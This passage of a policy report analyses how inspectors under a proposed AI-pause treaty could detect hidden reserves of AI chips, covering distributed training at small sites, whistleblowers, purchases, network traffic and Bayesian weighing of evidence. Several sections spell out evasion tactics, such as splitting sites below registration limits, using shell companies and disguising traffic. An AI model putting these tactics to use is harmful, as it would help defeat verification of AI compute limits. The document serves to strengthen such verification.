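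The results for the large runs are extrapolations. Rahman fitted key parts of the model to experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The result for 10²⁴ operations is much closer to what researchers have demonstrated. It is also the most troubling for the draft treaty, because two sites with 32 chips between them could exceed its training limit within two years. An owner could do this with 0.03 percent of the reserve and leave the rest in storage.

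Violations are also harder to prove at sites this small. Under the draft treaty, 16 H100s in one place don't have to be registered unless they are part of a larger network, so an inspector who found them would have to prove that they were. An unregistered site of 1,000 chips would be a violation by itself.

Rahman also found that owners could exploit older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. He recommends requiring registration above either the compute limit or the memory limit. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for the same model quality.

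### Would somebody talk?

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that an owner would be highly unlikely to succeed in keeping an illicit distributed training operation secret. The argument relies mostly on evidence from people and records, since Rahman accepts that heat and power monitoring would miss sites below the registration limit. The Malaysian raids suggest that such monitoring might catch some of these sites, although the raided sites were probably a few times larger and many were stealing power.

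MIRI expects a distributed operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each for installation and repairs. Any of these technicians could report the operation in return for protection or a reward. But the largest run in the table needs 4,706 sites, and the smallest needs two. The argument is therefore strongest for very large runs and gives little reason to expect that someone would report a modest violation of the treaty.

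The reserve may also need fewer staff than the number of sites suggests. At the failure rate Meta recorded with its H100s, the reserve would have about 48 hardware failures a day. If each technician could handle two a day, 24 on duty would be enough. Installing 6,250 sites in six months would take about 100 people if each two-person crew finished one site a day.

Suppose about 120 people know enough to report the operation. With the same 1 percent annual risk per person as in the warehouse example, the operation would have only a 16 percent chance of staying secret for a year and a half. At 0.1 percent per person, the chance would be 83 percent. A company that hires contractors might face the higher rate, while a government that uses vetted staff might achieve the lower one.

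Rahman similarly rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but gives them a low rating against states. He gives challenge inspections a medium rating against both. He concludes that no single method would defeat a determined state, but a combination could expose its operation.

### Purchases and traffic between sites

Purchases could also expose a private owner. Rahman argues that buying hundreds of millions of dollars of AI hardware is easy to detect in a market economy, and that auditors could look for large orders split into small ones, as banks do with suspicious cash deposits. Splitting the reserve also creates hundreds or thousands of leases. At the 5,000 to 6,000 ringgit a month that the miners in Johor paid, renting 1,000 buildings would cost only about $16 million a year, less than 1 percent of the price of the chips.

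These records help less if the owner bought the chips before the agreement. MIRI assumes that the parties would locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. But if they found 99 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 200,000 would still be missing, which is twice the reserve.

Traffic between the sites might offer a better chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training cluster's most distinctive traffic normally stays on its internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. If the owner splits the cluster, some of that traffic has to travel between buildings. Encryption hides its content, but an internet provider can still measure how much data each site sends and where it goes.

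Rahman considers this evidence very weak. His model needs less than 40 megabits a second per site, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. The owner can vary the timing, insert pauses and send the data through intermediate servers. But a site that used 40 megabits a second continuously would transfer about 13 terabytes a month, far more than a typical household. That traffic would stand out in a house but much less in an office, where ten security cameras could send as much.

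Slower connections would hinder training. Rahman estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would need $2.8 billion of hardware at 10 megabits a second, compared with $31 million at 100. He nevertheless advises against limiting internet speeds, because doing so would affect millions of innocent customers. A state that owned the hidden chips could also avoid public internet providers by using its own fibre-optic cables.

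The traffic also disappears if the sites don't train a model together. An owner could put a finished model on the chips at each site and give every site different work, such as writing software or searching for security flaws. The sites would then need to exchange only instructions and results, which could be as small as ordinary email.

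## Combining the signatures into one judgement

Analysts looking for a hidden reserve will usually have only inconclusive evidence, such as an odd electricity load, a gap in customs figures, a rumour, and several searches that found nothing. To combine this evidence into a single probability, they need to know how often each sign appears when there is no reserve, and which signs could mislead them for the same reason.

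### Adding up the signs

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if there is a reserve ÷ chance of it if there is none

Odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. In an example with invented probabilities, analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a reserve, and then they find a large load that nobody can explain. If half of the countries with a reserve have such a load, and a tenth of those without one do, the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the original odds by 5 gives odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of 36 percent.

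The analysts then find a gap in the country's customs figures. They expect such a gap in 80 percent of countries with a reserve and 20 percent of those without, so the ratio is 4. If the two signs are independent, the analysts can multiply their ratios, which gives odds of 20 to 9, or a 69 percent probability that the country has a reserve.

But the load and the gap may share an innocent cause, such as a boom in legal data centres, which can produce both unexplained loads and confusing import figures. If 60 percent of the honest countries with such a load also have a customs gap, the ratio for the gap falls from 4 to 1.33, and the probability rises only to 43 percent. Analysts therefore need to ask how often each new sign appears in innocent cases that already show the earlier ones. Chillers, a substation and a row of backup generators together count for little more than one sign, because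 most large data centres have all three.

### What an empty search means

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a search would miss a running reserve 30 percent of the time, and would raise no alarm in 95 percent of countries that have no reserve. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. If the analysts initially put the probability of a reserve at 10 percent, an empty search lowers it to about 3 percent.

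The same search is much less informative about unpowered chips in a warehouse. If it would miss a stored reserve 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.95, and the probability falls only to 9.5 percent.

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, if any reserve would be running | After an empty search, if any reserve would be in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
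| 30% | 12% | 29% |
| 50% | 24% | 49% |

The final judgement depends heavily on the starting probability. A government that initially thinks its rival is as likely as not to be cheating would still put the chance of a running reserve at 24 percent after a search that finds nothing. A more trusting government could consider the matter closed after the same result.

Analysts usually won't know whether a reserve would be running or in storage. If they consider both equally likely, they start with a 5 percent chance of each. The empty search lowers the chance of a running reserve to 1.6 percent but leaves the chance of a stored one at 4.9 percent. The stored reserve now accounts for three-quarters of the 6.6 percent total, so the analysts should turn from evidence of heat and power use to evidence about purchases and people.

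Repeating the search helps only if the next attempt could succeed where the last one failed. A second, independent search for a running reserve would lower the probability that one exists from 3.4 to 1.1 percent, but another photograph of the same well-disguised building would barely change it. Even five independent searches would leave the chance of a stored reserve at 7.8 percent.

Analysts also need to know how complete a search was. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a site's absence from it is very weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

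### When one government controls both records

Suppose analysts check a country's electricity records and its customs declarations, and each check would miss a running reserve 30 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss it 9 percent of the time. If analysts had put the probability of a running reserve at 10 percent, finding nothing in either check would then lower it to about 1 percent.

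The result changes if the suspected government keeps both sets of records. If there is a 25 percent chance that it falsifies both together, and ordinary errors account for the other five percentage points of each check's miss rate, both checks fail together about 25 percent of the time. Using both then lowers the probability to 3.0 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for one alone. The second record adds almost nothing, and a third from the same government would add no more than the second.

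A foreign seller's ledger could be more useful even if it is less complete. Suppose analysts using it would miss half of all reserves, for reasons unrelated to the government's records, and would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of honest countries. If they found nothing in the ledger or the electricity records, the probability of a reserve would fall to 1.8 percent.

Storage is another shared cause of failure, because neither power meters nor thermal cameras can detect unplugged chips. Analysts looking for a stored reserve should therefore count the two methods as one sign at most.

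### Three strategies

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centres are hard to find. They give three other reasons: distributed training could let many data centres work as one, chips are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and only a few companies make chips. Inspectors would locate the chips at an initial date, or as they left the factory, and then monitor them continuously.

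This strategy still covers unplugged chips, because their serial numbers stay on the list. Its weak point is the first count, since an owner who keeps chips out of it may never have to account for them. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres.

Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification that would not all fail together. They propose six: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar quantities, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They describe the layers as "largely independent" and believe that each could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

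The layers are less independent when the target is a hidden reserve. Inspectors can attach data taps and power sensors only to chips they have already found. These devices still help indirectly, because an owner who can't misuse declared chips needs undeclared ones. But the search depends mostly on the three layers that rely on people, and a small, loyal staff could defeat much of each. Satellite images, which Baker and colleagues treat only as a supplement, don't depend on the same people.

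Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that are not under control. They expect the third task to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Smaller hidden sites are harder to find, while monitored chips remain under observation however low that amount is, and new chips still come from a few factories.

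They conclude that finding hidden chips determines whether verification succeeds, because inspectors who can't find them can monitor only what the parties choose to show. However, they don't recommend concentrating research on this task, since progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

### How much could China divert before a deal?

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's chips. It estimates that with a competent effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out the plan competently.

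*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports that 0.001 percent of world capacity in the scenario is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 280 million. The interval therefore runs from about 280,000 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. The project's median is 1.5 million, or 15 times the reserve in the running case.

Nobody has measured this quantity. The project team calls its modelling a best guess, and its members had different intuitions about it. The estimate covers only the diversion itself, before any search for the chips. The team expects the United States would very likely detect a covert project of that size eventually, but is less sure of this.

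"Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. China could obtain the full amount even if the United States had strong suspicions, like those about Megaspeed's uncounted GPUs. The interval is therefore better read as the amount China could obtain without the United States being able to prove it.

The upper end looks fairly low compared with recent smuggling. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate, 380,000 H100-equivalents may have gone undetected, which is 1.9 percent of world sales up to the end of 2025. Controls under the scenario would be much stricter than today's export rules, but inspectors would face a government rather than traders.

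Hamamoto also describes how the scenario accounts for existing chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their chips first. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of world capacity. About 1 percent of sales cannot be traced to a destination. Satellite images help locate half of these chips, and both governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest.

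These are events in a story, so they aren't evidence that satellites would find half of the missing chips. Even if satellites did find half, the remaining 0.5 percent would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 14 times the reserve. An owner could also divide the reserve among 100 shell companies with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which would put every company below the 2,800 threshold.

### Where the strategies really differ

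The strategies are mostly compatible. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how large a reserve must be to matter, how much time there is to prepare, and how much access states will grant.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit the size of a training run. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The reserve would reach the lowest in seven hours and the highest in about 290 days. A three-month search would be far too slow to enforce the lowest limit but could still stop a run before it reached the highest.

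How much a hidden reserve matters also depends on the size of the declared stock. World capacity in the AI 2040 scenario reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, according to Hamamoto, so the reserve would be one part in 600,000 of world capacity. It would matter far more if the agreement had shut down most declared chips. A reserve too small to matter at first may also become important later, because better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

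Which tools are ready depends on how much warning negotiators have. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues say the same of their technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation. With only a year, negotiators would have to depend on whistleblowers, interviews, sales records and physical inspections.

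The methods also differ in the access they need. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, but only if states let inspectors into their data centres. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would be useful before a deal or after a state refuses inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is harder for other countries to verify. A government could therefore be almost certain that a rival has a hidden stock of chips and still fail to persuade anyone else, especially if publishing its evidence would expose an informant.

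### Turning weak signs into visits and questions

A sign can justify further checks long before it would justify an accusation. The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of mistake:

Minimum probability = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose missing a real reserve is 20 times as harmful as making an unnecessary visit. A visit is then worthwhile if the probability that a reserve exists exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent. If wrongly imposing sanctions would do four times as much harm as leaving a real reserve unpunished, sanctions are justified only if that probability exceeds 80 percent.

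In the example above, the 9.5 percent chance of a stored reserve is high enough to justify a visit, but it applies to the whole country, so the inspectors don't know where to go. They first need evidence that narrows the search, such as an invoice naming a freight company that has used 40 of the country's 2,000 guarded, climate-controlled warehouses. Suppose the reserve is in one of the 2,000, and the inspectors think there is an even chance that it is among the 40. At ten visits a week, they could check all 40 in four weeks. They would need nearly two years to have the same chance of finding it by visiting the 2,000 in random order.

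Questioning a buyer is usually cheaper than visiting its sites. Inspectors can ask where its chips are and request a response from a random sample of working machines. An honest company should be able to answer, but a dishonest one has to refuse or invent details that inspectors can check. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume a refusal indicates a more serious breach.

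Weak signs also make interviews more useful. Inspectors with a waybill for a March delivery can separately ask the warehouse manager and the driver what arrived that month. If the answers conflict, the inspectors have another reason to open the building. Without the waybill, they might not know whom to interview.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to do prohibited work. The agencies could then look for chip rentals and hiring in financial data, and interview researchers and people close to them. These methods are better suited to finding a stock of chips that somebody is using or preparing to use. Storing chips in a sealed warehouse doesn't require AI researchers, so the buyer's accountants and the freight company's staff would be more useful witnesses in that case.

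The same paper proposes sting operations, in which agents might pose as a covert project looking for chips. A sting could catch a company willing to rent or sell its reserve, but a government that keeps chips for itself has no reason to respond.

Whistleblowers could provide the missing address. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. It also proposes that world leaders declare that taking part in covert development is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. Knowing that orders would not excuse them might persuade some staff to report the project.

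Inspectors still have to weigh each tip. Suppose a country with a reserve has a 10 percent chance of producing a tip in a given year, while an honest country has a 0.5 percent chance of producing a false one. The likelihood ratio is 20, so if inspectors initially put the probability of a reserve at 10 percent, a tip raises it to 69 percent. A large cash reward might double the chance of a genuine tip but raise the chance of a false one to 5 percent. The ratio would then fall to 4, and a tip would raise the probability only to 31 percent. The reward could still be worthwhile, because it would make a genuine tip more likely and inspectors could rule out most false ones with a visit.

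### What a false accusation costs

If a search wrongly flags 5 percent of honest countries, an agreement with 20 honest members will produce one false alarm on average each time inspectors search them all. Members would soon distrust inspectors who made public accusations on that basis, and might then ignore a correct warning or leave the agreement.

For example, in 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated for months for access to the site and promised food aid during the same period. When an American team visited in May 1999, it found empty tunnels. The visit settled that suspicion, but it took money and diplomatic effort.

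The 2003 invasion of Iraq had far worse consequences. The American and British governments justified it largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but investigators found no stockpiles afterwards. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. His account appeared in many official reports, so readers who treated each report as independent evidence would have greatly overestimated the support for the claim.

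Fear of making a mistaken accusation can also discourage governments from using their inspection rights. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none had done so by the mid-2020s. An AI agreement could make mistakes less embarrassing by giving inspectors a fixed number of visits each year, with some sites chosen at random. They could then check a suspicious building without publicly accusing its owner.

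Visits also put legitimate secrets at risk, and a government might invent a suspicion to see inside a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend technologies that protect confidential data, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Such approval would make false accusations less likely, but it would take time, and a short training run could finish before it was granted.

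Penalties involve a similar trade-off. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model from cryptography in which a cheat wants to avoid being caught. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain. With a 70 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 1.4 times the gain. For a stored reserve with a 10 percent chance of detection, it must be more than ten times the gain. But a harsher penalty would do more harm to an innocent party, so inspectors would need stronger proof for stored chips, where they are least likely to have it.
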